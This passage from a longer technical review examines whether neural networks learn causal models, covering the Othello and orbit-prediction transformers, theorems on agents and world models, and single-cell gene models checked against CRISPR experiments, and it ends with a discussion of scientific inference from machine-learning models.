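For example, suppose the third token puts attention weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625 on the first, second and third tokens. Dividing each by 0.625, the third token's weight on itself, gives effects on the third token of 0.2, 0.4 and 1. If the same calculation gives the first token an effect of 0.5 on the second, the path through the second token accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the first token's whole effect on the third. The method therefore draws no direct arrow from the first token to the third, even though the third attends to the first. Real weights never match this neatly, so Rohekar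 and colleagues use statistical tests of whether two tokens are independent once others are held fixed.

The interpretation needs several assumptions:

- Effects are linear, and the noise terms are normal, independent and equally variable.
- Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its effects (the causal Markov condition).
- No independence is a coincidence, as when two paths happen to cancel (faithfulness).
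- Each sequence has its own causal model for each head in the last layer, so the method doesn't yield one graph for a whole subject.

The order of the tokens also fixes the direction of every arrow, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. This works for a record of moves in a game but less well for ordinary language, where a sentence can mention the effect before the cause, as in "The street was wet because it had rained."

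Rohekar and colleagues tested one model trained on about 132,000 real Othello games and another trained on about 2.9 million chess games. They gave the models sequences of random legal moves, which look quite different from games people play to win. The Othello model continued with a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. The researchers also computed a confidence score for each sequence, which measures how clearly the tests separate dependent tokens from independent ones. In both games, the models made legal moves more often when the score was high.

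The extra tests do seem to add information beyond the raw attention weights. With all the extra tests, the scores for legal and illegal moves differed significantly for sequences of 15 to 22 moves, compared with only sequences of 20 moves when using the raw weights alone. Removing low-scoring heads also harmed the models' play less than removing high-scoring ones.

This is decent evidence that the high-scoring heads help to produce legal moves, but weaker evidence that the graphs are correct, because the score measures how clear a graph is, and a clear graph can be wrong. Rohekar and colleagues illustrate the match between graphs and rules with a game of each kind. In the Othello example, black's second move is possible only because black's first move flipped a certain disc, and the graph has an arrow between the two moves. Checking many graphs against the rules in this way would be a better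 test. They also accept that attention captures associations, the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, so the causal reading depends on the assumptions.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A more general argument for a match starts from behaviour. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on its surroundings. Someone then intervenes on the surroundings and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of what the best possible policy would bring.

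They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under a large enough set of interventions determine the causal graph of everything that affects the reward, along with its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

The proof works by locating the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose it snows on 30% of nights, and an agent that can't see outside bets on "snow" or "clear". We tell it that the city has ordered a drill. A good agent still bets on "clear", but an agent that modelled ploughs as network A does would bet on "snow" and lose 70% of the time.

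To recover the 30% from the good agent's bets, we tell it that snow machines will cover the city with probability $q$, and that otherwise there will be a drill. If $p$ is the probability of snow during a drill, the total probability of snow is $q + (1-q)p$. The best bet changes when this reaches one half, so

$$p = \frac{0.5 - q}{1-q}$$

If an agent switches at $q = 2/7$, we can infer that $p$ is 0.3. With enough mixtures of this kind, we can work out the whole model.

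An ordinary accuracy test covers only the case where nobody has intervened, and networks A and B both pass it. The theorem applies only to an agent that makes good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable and under mixtures of those interventions. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent trained only on observations can't learn to adapt to these interventions unless other assumptions settle which variable causes which. The earlier argument about two worlds with the same data therefore still holds, and the theorem shows how much an agent must have learned if it does adapt.

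The theorem also doesn't show where a network would store the causal model. "Learned" here means that somebody could calculate the model from the agent's decisions, so patching won't necessarily find a component for each cause. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change its environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do alter their surroundings. An agent that can achieve many goals with several steps must have learned the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. If $P$ is one of these probabilities, $n$ the largest number of sub-goals in a goal and $\delta$ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, we can recover $P$ from the agent's choices with an error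 of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a probability is 0.5 and the agent matches the best possible one on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

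But a model of what each action leads to can leave out some causes. If two features of the environment, $X$ and $Y$, change in the same step, nearly all transition probabilities are compatible with both $X$ causing $Y$ and $Y$ causing $X$. An agent can be perfect at reaching its goals without having determined which one causes the other.

Success at a single task is even weaker evidence. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Two of the systems earned high rewards even when their forecasts soon diverged from what happened. In one of these, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned dynamics alone. When the system worked from images, its reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks,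 because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model of the machine.

### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example of accurate prediction without the expected causal model. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn this force law.

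Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of the planets and their suns. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that leaves each planet where it was.

They then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a new task, to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system. It received 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them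 Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't even include the distance. As a control, they gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

One objection is that the control had information the transformer lacked. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but barely changes its orbit, because a heavier planet is also harder to accelerate. So when planets are much lighter than their sun, no network can infer their masses or the strength of the forces on them from their orbits.

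Vafa and colleagues largely accounted for the missing masses. For our own solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that its largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger experiment, the fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. That version still gave a wrong formula, $m_1/e^r$, where $r$ is the distance. The missing masses may explain some of the strange formulas, but not the whole failure.

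### What the orbit test leaves open

The test shows how a network extrapolates when it learns a new task from a few examples. It doesn't show which information the activations contain, because fine-tuning may fail to use information that is there. Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with networks trained on Othello. Probes can read the board from such networks almost perfectly, but these networks didn't reliably use the board when learning new tasks. The transformer scored 0.46 (1 is perfect) at telling apart two boards that allowed the same moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. It apparently generalised partly from the legal moves, which its training had rewarded.

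The test also requires researchers to propose a world model to look for. A network that fails to extrapolate according to Newton's laws might be using another description that is correct but limited.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that this is close to what happens once a problem with the input is fixed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. In their trained network, the best linear read-out of a coordinate from its token's vector explained only about 86% of the variance. A network can hardly calculate the distance between objects if it doesn't represent their positions accurately.

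Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and searched its activations for two kinds of quantity with linear probes:

| Past positions available | Variance explained, force | Variance explained, shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
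| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would, when it is given a long history of positions, and to calculate the force when it is given only two. The networks with long histories also predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing the most accurate network would mean choosing the less Newtonian one.

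The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds. If $r_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $a$ the acceleration, then roughly

$$r_{t+1} = 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A network that receives only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ has to calculate something like $a$, the force per unit mass, to predict well. Limiting the history therefore builds in much of what we hoped the network would discover. The evidence for both kinds of network also comes only from probes, so it doesn't show what the networks use. A natural next step would be to patch the force values and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

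Adding physical knowledge during training helps, though unevenly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers on orbits and then fine-tuned them to predict forces. They scored how well the predicted force directions agreed with the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement. A plain network scored 0.337. A network that used positions relative to the star, with an extra training signal about how each body moves, scored 0.544. This comparison uses one training run of each network. Direction is also easier to predict than strength, because the force always points towards the star, whatever the masses.

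Christou and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts don't always follow the laws of physics more closely. Angular momentum, a measure of a body's orbital motion, should stay constant in these systems. The network with the smallest position error had more drift in angular momentum than another network whose position error was three times as large.

### Language models and reports of experiments

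Language models need separate treatment because their training text includes reports of experiments. A model trained on a news story about a plough drill on a clear night could learn what network A had no chance to learn.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. They describe a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables record causal facts about another system. For example, one variable might be whether an encyclopedia says that snow brings out ploughs, and its value depends on what people have found out about snow. A language model that learns correlations between such statements can recite a correct causal fact, much as a parrot would. In their tests, the models of the time were not good even at this kind of recitation.

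The argument is convincing about where a model's knowledge comes from, but less convincing as a limit on what the model can do with it. Someone who learned from a textbook that snow brings out ploughs also relies on other people's evidence, yet can work out what a plough drill would do in a city that no textbook mentions. To distinguish such reasoning from recitation, we would have to ask the model about systems that don't appear in its training text.

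Passive training can also teach a model to discover causal links by experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents to imitate records of an expert that first experimented and then used what it had found. The agents never acted during training, but when they could act at test time, they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models could also apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

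This contradicts the point about parrots less than it seems to, because the agents learned a method from passive data and got the new causal facts from their own experiments. Similarly, a language model that can run experiments can find out things that its training data don't reveal, but the evidence for its conclusion is then the experiment, which other people can examine.

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues is also more relevant to language models that work as agents than to models that only continue a text, because success at many long tasks comes closer to meeting its conditions than accuracy on the next word does. But the proof assumes a finite environment whose workings don't change, and a limit on how often the agent fails across a set of goals. These assumptions may not hold for an agent working on the internet.

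Vafa and colleagues found that a language model can fail to apply a law even when its training text contained it. They tested three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training text must have contained Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at 10 of them. The prompt asked for the missing values without mentioning that they were forces.

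Anyone who recognises the inverse-square pattern can predict the other forces from one labelled value. In the example prompt, the force is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying that force by the squared distance, about 728.3, gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 0.0000323. Most of the models' predictions were poor, and the formulas that symbolic regression produced for them were not Newton's.

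The models may have failed to recognise the numbers as forces, which is different from having a wrong theory of gravity. The experiment was also small, with five solar systems per model, and today's models are much stronger.

### Changing what a network encodes about causes

Suppose researchers find where a model encodes a causal relation and change it there. Network B from the snowplough example shows what they would learn. During a drill with 20 ploughs, its gate is 0 and it predicts 5 cm of snow. If we set the gate to 1, it predicts 10 cm. The network now treats ploughs as a source of snow during a drill, rather than as irrelevant, and we can explain every step of the change.

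The reverse experiment works on network A, whose gate is stuck at 1. Setting the gate to 0 during a drill changes the prediction from 10 cm to 5 cm. One of the two interventions made a correct causal judgement wrong and the other made a wrong one correct, but both are equally successful as experiments on a network. We can tell which intervention corrected the judgement only because we know how snow works.

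Such an experiment could still help show whether a language model uses a single encoded relation whenever it reasons about ploughs and snow. If changing one internal state altered the model's answers about drills, its advice to a mayor who wants snow at Christmas and its explanation of last night's traffic, that would be strong evidence that it does. If only one of these changed, the model would more likely be relying on separate associations.

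Richens and colleagues warn that using such consistency to show that an agent has a world model risks being circular. They argue that assuming an agent will behave well under interventions is almost the same as assuming it already has a causal model. The warning applies less to experiments like those on Othello, where researchers measured the behaviour instead of assuming it and could have found that the moves didn't fit the edited board.

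A model could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about how ploughs affect snowfall. To check, the city would have to send out its ploughs on randomly chosen nights and measure the snowfall.

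## What happened when findings from biological models were checked against biology?

Researchers who compared transformers trained on gene activity with experiments on living cells found real biological structure in the models, but little of it helped predict the effects of switching off a gene. Some predictions have held up in the laboratory, and the best confirmed came from editing a model's input rather than its internal states.

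### Two experiments on the same gene

Researchers can change a gene's value inside a network and also switch off the same gene in real cells, a check that is rarely possible outside biology. In the Othello experiments, they needed to know the rules to judge whether the internal board was right, but with cells, researchers can use an experiment to find an answer that nobody knew beforehand.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers that process a cell roughly as a language model processes a sentence, with genes as the tokens. Geneformer receives a list of the cell's genes ranked by relative activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its measured level. Both learned by filling in hidden information, Geneformer from about 30 million cells and scGPT from about 33 million. Each attention head computes a weight for every pair of genes. A large weight can be read as a sign that one gene regulates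 the other, and both models' developers presented this use of the weights as a key application.

The experiments on real cells are CRISPR screens. Researchers use a guide molecule to direct a protein to a chosen gene, where the protein can turn the gene's activity down (a knockdown) or up. They do this for many genes, each in a different group of cells, and measure how the activity of other genes changes. One large screen covers 2,024 genes in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a line of human leukaemia cells.

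### Predicting the effects of a knockdown

In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) used this screen to test whether attention predicts the effects of knockdowns. For each of 280 knocked-down genes, Kendiukhov ranked 1,999 other genes by the attention Geneformer gave to the pair, averaged over 2,000 untreated cells. A second ranking used the correlation between the two genes' activity in the same cells. If attention reflects regulation, the genes whose activity changed after the knockdown should be near the top of the first ranking.

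The score for such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above a randomly chosen gene that didn't. Suppose two genes that changed have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three that didn't have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The first gene ranks above all three and the second ranks above two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

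Kendiukhov repeated the test on RPE1, a line of cells from the retina:

| Ranking based on | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties of the gene, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change in the combined score when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than correlation, which can be calculated without a neural network. On a smaller set of 151 knockdowns, variance did much better than both, even though it ranks genes the same way whichever gene researchers knock down. A method can therefore score well on this test without any information about regulation, just by identifying which genes change easily or in ways that are easy to detect.

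Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds anything to that knowledge by training a simple classifier on three properties of each gene: its variance, its average activity and the share of cells in which the measurement missed it. Adding attention made practically no difference. When Kendiukhov compared only genes with similar properties, attention alone still scored 0.609 in K562 cells, so a little signal remained, but that signal didn't improve the classifier.

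In RPE1 cells, attention clearly beat correlation, but adding attention didn't improve the classifier there either. Attention's lead therefore seems to come from tracking the simple properties more closely, so it isn't good evidence that Geneformer learned how these cells regulate their genes. The lead also depends on the experiment. In K562 cells whose genes researchers had turned up instead of down, correlation beat attention, 0.65 to 0.55.

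A test can also find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Kendiukhov simulated cells with planted regulation, and adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. The test can therefore detect regulation in the simulation. But every simulated gene had the same variance, so the pair scores didn't have to compete with differences in variance as a predictor. The result doesn't show that the test would detect a weak signal in real cells.

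There is better evidence that attention reflects some gene regulation. Kendiukhov took nine transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and tested whether attention in Geneformer's last layer distinguished their known direct targets from other genes. The targets came from TRRUST, a database of regulation reported in experiments. The average AUROC was 0.672, and all nine transcription factors scored above the chance level of 0.5.

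This is compatible with the failure to predict knockdowns, because direct regulation differs from the effects of a knockdown. A cell may compensate for the loss of a regulator, so that the regulator's target hardly changes, and a gene's expression may change only because of a long chain of other changes. The earlier version of the study, Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), stated a stronger conclusion in its title. The published version limits the negative result to predicting the effects of knockdowns, which fits the evidence better.

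### Removing the heads that match known regulation

If a few heads hold Geneformer's knowledge of regulation, removing them should make its attention a worse guide to knockdowns. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST and removed the best ones:

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
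| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing 20 random attention heads did more damage than removing the 50 that best matched known regulation. Kendiukhov concluded that the matching heads matter less than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread across the network.

That conclusion is shaky. All the differences are small, and according to the preprint's supplement, removing 50 random heads lowered the score by only 0.0002. The drop of 0.007 from removing 20 random heads may therefore reflect which heads were drawn more than the effect of removing random heads in general.

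Some of the other results may reflect where the score was measured. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, as did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, whereas removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. The baseline score of 0.704 comes from attention weights in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also measured the score there after each removal, nothing removed later could have affected it, because a transformer computes its layers in order. Attention matches TRRUST best in the late layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads may have been too late in the network for their removal to affect the score. Random heads come from all depths, which would explain why removing them had a larger effect.

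Kendiukhov checked that interventions took effect by comparing the network's activations with and without them. Each of the six interventions tested this way either removed an MLP or made a head attend equally to every gene. All six changed the activations, and the largest cosine distance for each ranged from 0.023 to 0.190 (0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle). Equalising the attention of the ten heads that best matched TRRUST changed the model's final logits 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads.

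The checks show that the interventions worked, but they also count against the conclusion. The heads that match known regulation affect the model's output more than random heads do. These matching heads seem unimportant only when the outcome is how well attention scores rank genes after a knockdown, which isn't a prediction Geneformer makes.

The published version adds an experiment on scGPT that doesn't have this problem. Kendiukhov removed heads during the model's run, let the change affect all later layers, and measured how well the attention weights still matched TRRUST:

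| Tissue | Before removal | Change, 20 best matches removed | Average change, 20 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 |

Removing heads clearly had an effect, but removing the best-matching heads didn't consistently matter more than removing random ones. The results for random heads also varied widely from draw to draw, with standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.054. This is fair evidence that scGPT's match with known regulation doesn't depend on any small set of heads. It doesn't show whether anything in the network could predict the effects of a knockdown.

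### Features that affect the network

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream activations of Geneformer and scGPT into more than 107,000 features in total. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five biological databases. For example, one Geneformer feature responds most strongly to genes involved in cell division.

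To test whether Geneformer uses such features, Kendiukhov removed 50 of them from layer 11, one at a time, and measured how the model's logits changed. The effect on genes related to a feature's database entry was 2.36 times the effect on other genes for the median feature, and 114.5 times for the most specific one. Kendiukhov had picked features with many database entries, so the typical feature may be less specific, but this is direct evidence that some biologically meaningful features affect the model's output.

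In scGPT, the same experiment gave a median ratio of 0.98, meaning no specificity. That result is hard to interpret because nobody had saved the genes' activity levels, so Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same level.

Kendiukhov next ran cells from 100 real knockdowns through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation differed from that in untreated cells. At least one feature changed in 92 cases, but the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested. That was 6.2%, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. Training the autoencoders on cells from several tissues raised the count to 5 of 48, though three transcription factors that had passed before now failed.

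Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer detects that a cell has changed but has learned little about which gene regulates which. The first claim is well supported, but the second also depends on the reference data and the design of the experiment. The TRRUST database lists only a fraction of real regulation, each knockdown had just 20 cells, and an average of only 2.5 features changed per knockdown, which left few chances for a match. Geneformer also received cells in which the knockdown had already happened, so it didn't have to predict the effects.

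Kendiukhov removed features from the model but didn't make the corresponding changes in cells to see whether the same genes respond.

### Simulated cells with known regulation

Incomplete databases are less of a problem when researchers define the gene regulation themselves. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and knew every connection between them. They trained a version of scGPT from scratch on 8 million undisturbed cells, then combined it with a second network and trained both on simulated experiments that disturbed each gene in turn. The training data therefore included interventions, as the argument about two worlds with the same data requires.

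In the simulation, a matrix $A$ holds the strength of each gene's direct influence on every other, and a vector $\gamma$ describes the disturbance. Then

$$\text{direct effects} = A\gamma, \qquad \text{total effects} = -A^{-1}\gamma$$

Suppose gene 1 raises gene 2 with strength 0.5, gene 2 raises gene 3 with strength 0.5, and each gene's activity decays at a rate of 1. A constant push of 1 on gene 1 eventually raises the activity of genes 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Gene 1 affects gene 3 only through gene 2, but someone who saw only the final levels could easily conclude that the effect is direct.

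Rezaei Jafari and colleagues mainly traced predictions back to their inputs instead of editing internal states. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from one predicted value and works backwards through the layers to divide it among the inputs. They calculated the share for the input that tells the model which gene to disturb and for the disturbed gene's normal activity.

Tracing to the first input recovered direct regulation about as well as looking at which genes the model predicted would change. The changes in the simulated data were a much better guide than either, so the data contained information about regulation that the model had not captured. Tracing to the gene's normal activity identified some direct targets, but it didn't show whether the influence raised or lowered their activity.

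A further test imitated a biologist with little prior knowledge. For each disturbance, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the six genes that changed most and revealed only which of them were direct targets. All the methods beat random targets and shuffled disturbances, but they did not do significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. They had found genes that tend to change, without distinguishing the direct targets among them, much as variance did in the real cells. Without the comparison to rewired networks, many readers would accept the results as proof that the model had learned the regulation.

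The tracing was still useful for judging the model. Early in training, it already recovered more regulation than it did in untrained networks, while the model's predictions did not. Predictions also tended to be more accurate for disturbances where more of the relevance went to the input that named the disturbed gene. But these results come from one model of one simple simulation, and the model's predictions were only moderately accurate.

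### Deleting genes from Geneformer's input

Geneformer's developers edit the input instead. They remove a gene from a cell's ranked list, run the model again, and compare the vectors it computes for the remaining genes with the original ones. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* describes the comparison, which uses cosine similarity. If a gene's vector changes from (1, 0) to either (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), the similarity is 0.8 and the shift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The shift therefore estimates how strongly the deletion affects a gene, but not whether that gene's activity rises or falls.

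At least one such prediction has passed a laboratory test. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Christina Theodoris, first author of the Geneformer paper, describes how simulated changes pointed to a transcription factor with a previously unknown role in heart muscle cells. Experiments confirmed that the cells need it to contract with normal force. The model had no extra training for this task.

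The laboratory experiment establishes this discovery about heart cells without relying on the model. Researchers used Geneformer to choose which gene to test. To judge how good it is at that, we would need to know how many of its candidates fail and whether a simpler method would have found the same gene. Theodoris says that Geneformer was consistently more accurate than older machine-learning methods across a range of tasks. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite recent benchmarks in which models of this kind did not consistently beat simpler ones at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

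The success also doesn't validate any account of how Geneformer works internally. Unlike activation patching, the deletion changes the model's input, much like changing a name in a prompt, so the result would be the same whichever heads or features carried the information.

Some researchers who use simulated deletions claim no more than this. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* applied them to seven genes that other evidence had linked to this inflammatory disease of the spine, and called the result a "computational prioritization metric, not direct causal proof". *Closing the loop* (2025) trained a model on the results of real experiments, which raised the share of its positive predictions that were correct in a test involving T cells. We would expect this improvement if data from undisturbed cells lack some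 of the information needed for these predictions.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on how a classifier detects Alzheimer's disease from people's blood samples. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dead cells, and the classifier was built on Pleiades, a model that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA, including the chemical marks known as methylation. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes versions with up to 7 billion parameters, and the classifier used the largest.

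Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes found accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length in the model's last layer. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked the disease to methylation but not to length.

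They next built a much simpler classifier that doesn't use Pleiades at all. It started from seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which makes 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were chosen most reliably when they resampled the data. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The researchers then tested the classifier on a separate group of 25 people:

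| Measures used | AUROC in the second group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result for fragment length is promising, but with 25 people the interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so there is only weak evidence that length is the better signal. The classifier that combined all three kinds of measure scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

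The second group differed from the first in age and in how doctors had diagnosed its members, and its samples may have been handled differently. A quirk of one laboratory would therefore probably not have carried over, but a confounder present in both groups could have. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal may come from the disease itself or from an artefact of how the data were collected.

The researchers in this study didn't edit Pleiades' activations, but used gradients to estimate what an edit would do. The interpretation of the nine features as "fragment length" rests on correlation. However, the test on new people doesn't depend on that interpretation being right, because it measured an association between fragment length and disease in blood samples. Fragment length also doesn't have to cause Alzheimer's to be useful in diagnosis, just as low blood pressure can warn of sepsis without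 causing it.

### Effects in the network and effects in the world

A finding can pass a test in the network, a test in the world, both or neither. The Alzheimer's study has no place in this scheme because it involved no intervention on either side. The other studies leave much of the table open:

| | Changing it in the world has the effect | Changing it in the world has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it in the network has the effect | Deleting genes from Geneformer's input pointed to a transcription factor that heart cells need in order to contract normally. For edits to internal states, the slot is open. | Ice-cream sales in World 1, an invented case. The slot is open for biology: Geneformer's features affect its output, but nobody made the matching changes in cells. |
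| Changing it in the network has no effect | Known gene regulation is a possible case. Removing the 50 Geneformer heads that best matched it had no clear effect on attention scores, but the test may have been unable to detect one. | Open. A pair of genes that showed no effect in either test would make a useful control. |

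## What evidence can carry a finding from the model to the world?

To show that a finding from a network also holds in the world, researchers need fresh data, assumptions about common causes and, for most causal claims, an experiment on the subject itself. The network can still help them estimate which things are correlated and choose which experiment to run.

### Two reasons to study a model

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon. Auditors start out distrusting the model and have facts or standards to check it against. Scientists have to trust it to some extent, because they hope it has picked up something they don't know. An experiment can suit one purpose but not the other. Giving a loan model an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years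 of work experience, may expose a fault in the model, but we can't learn anything about real borrowers from it.

Their example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real records from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to maths skills. Grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line, where $x$ is a student's Portuguese grade and 12.55 is the average:

$$\text{predicted maths grade} = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x - 12.55)$$

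Each number describes the students. A student with an average Portuguese grade has a predicted maths grade of 10.46, and the prediction rises by 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese (95% interval 0.63 to 0.91).

Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. Its mean squared error on test data is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, so the typical error falls from 4 points to about 3. Some of this improvement may come from the extra attributes rather than the network.

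No single number in the network can be interpreted the way the 0.77 can. A large weight can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Even a unit that seems to have one meaning often has several. One unit in an image network, for example, responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise". That seems too strong if "elements" includes combinations of units, such as the directions that researchers used to read and edit the Othello board, although the researchers needed the rules of the game to identify those directions.

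The network as a whole is easier to connect to the students. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error gives the average maths grade of students with a given set of attributes. A well-trained network approximates that average, so its predictions can be informative about students even if its weights don't correspond to anything.

### From a question to an estimate

Freiesleben and colleagues set out five steps for using a model in this way:

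1. **State the question exactly.** Laura wants the expected maths grade $Y$ for students with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$, written $E[Y \mid X_p]$.
2. **Check that a perfect predictor could answer it.** The perfect predictor $m(X)$ uses every attribute. Averaging it over the students with a given Portuguese grade gives the answer, because $E[Y \mid X_p] = E[m(X) \mid X_p]$.
3. **Turn the calculation into a procedure for any model.** A small error in the model should cause only a small error in the answer.
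4. **Estimate the answer from data.** Laura adds six copies of her records with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points either way, since she considers grades noisy. She then averages the network's predictions at each grade.
5. **Work out the uncertainty.** One part comes from the imperfect network, and the other from having a limited number of students to average over.

The network's predictions depend strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. Outside that range the intervals are wide, and few students scored below 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, which might have turned out differently with other training data. The intervals assume that training gives the right answer on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit can't be tested.

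Laura could have answered this question by simply averaging the real maths grades. A network is more useful when the outcome is expensive to measure or hasn't happened yet.

However carefully Laura makes the estimate, it is still an association, because none of the five steps involves changing anyone's Portuguese. More study time, for example, could raise grades in both Portuguese and maths. So Laura can't use the estimate to determine whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades.

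### Link uncertainty

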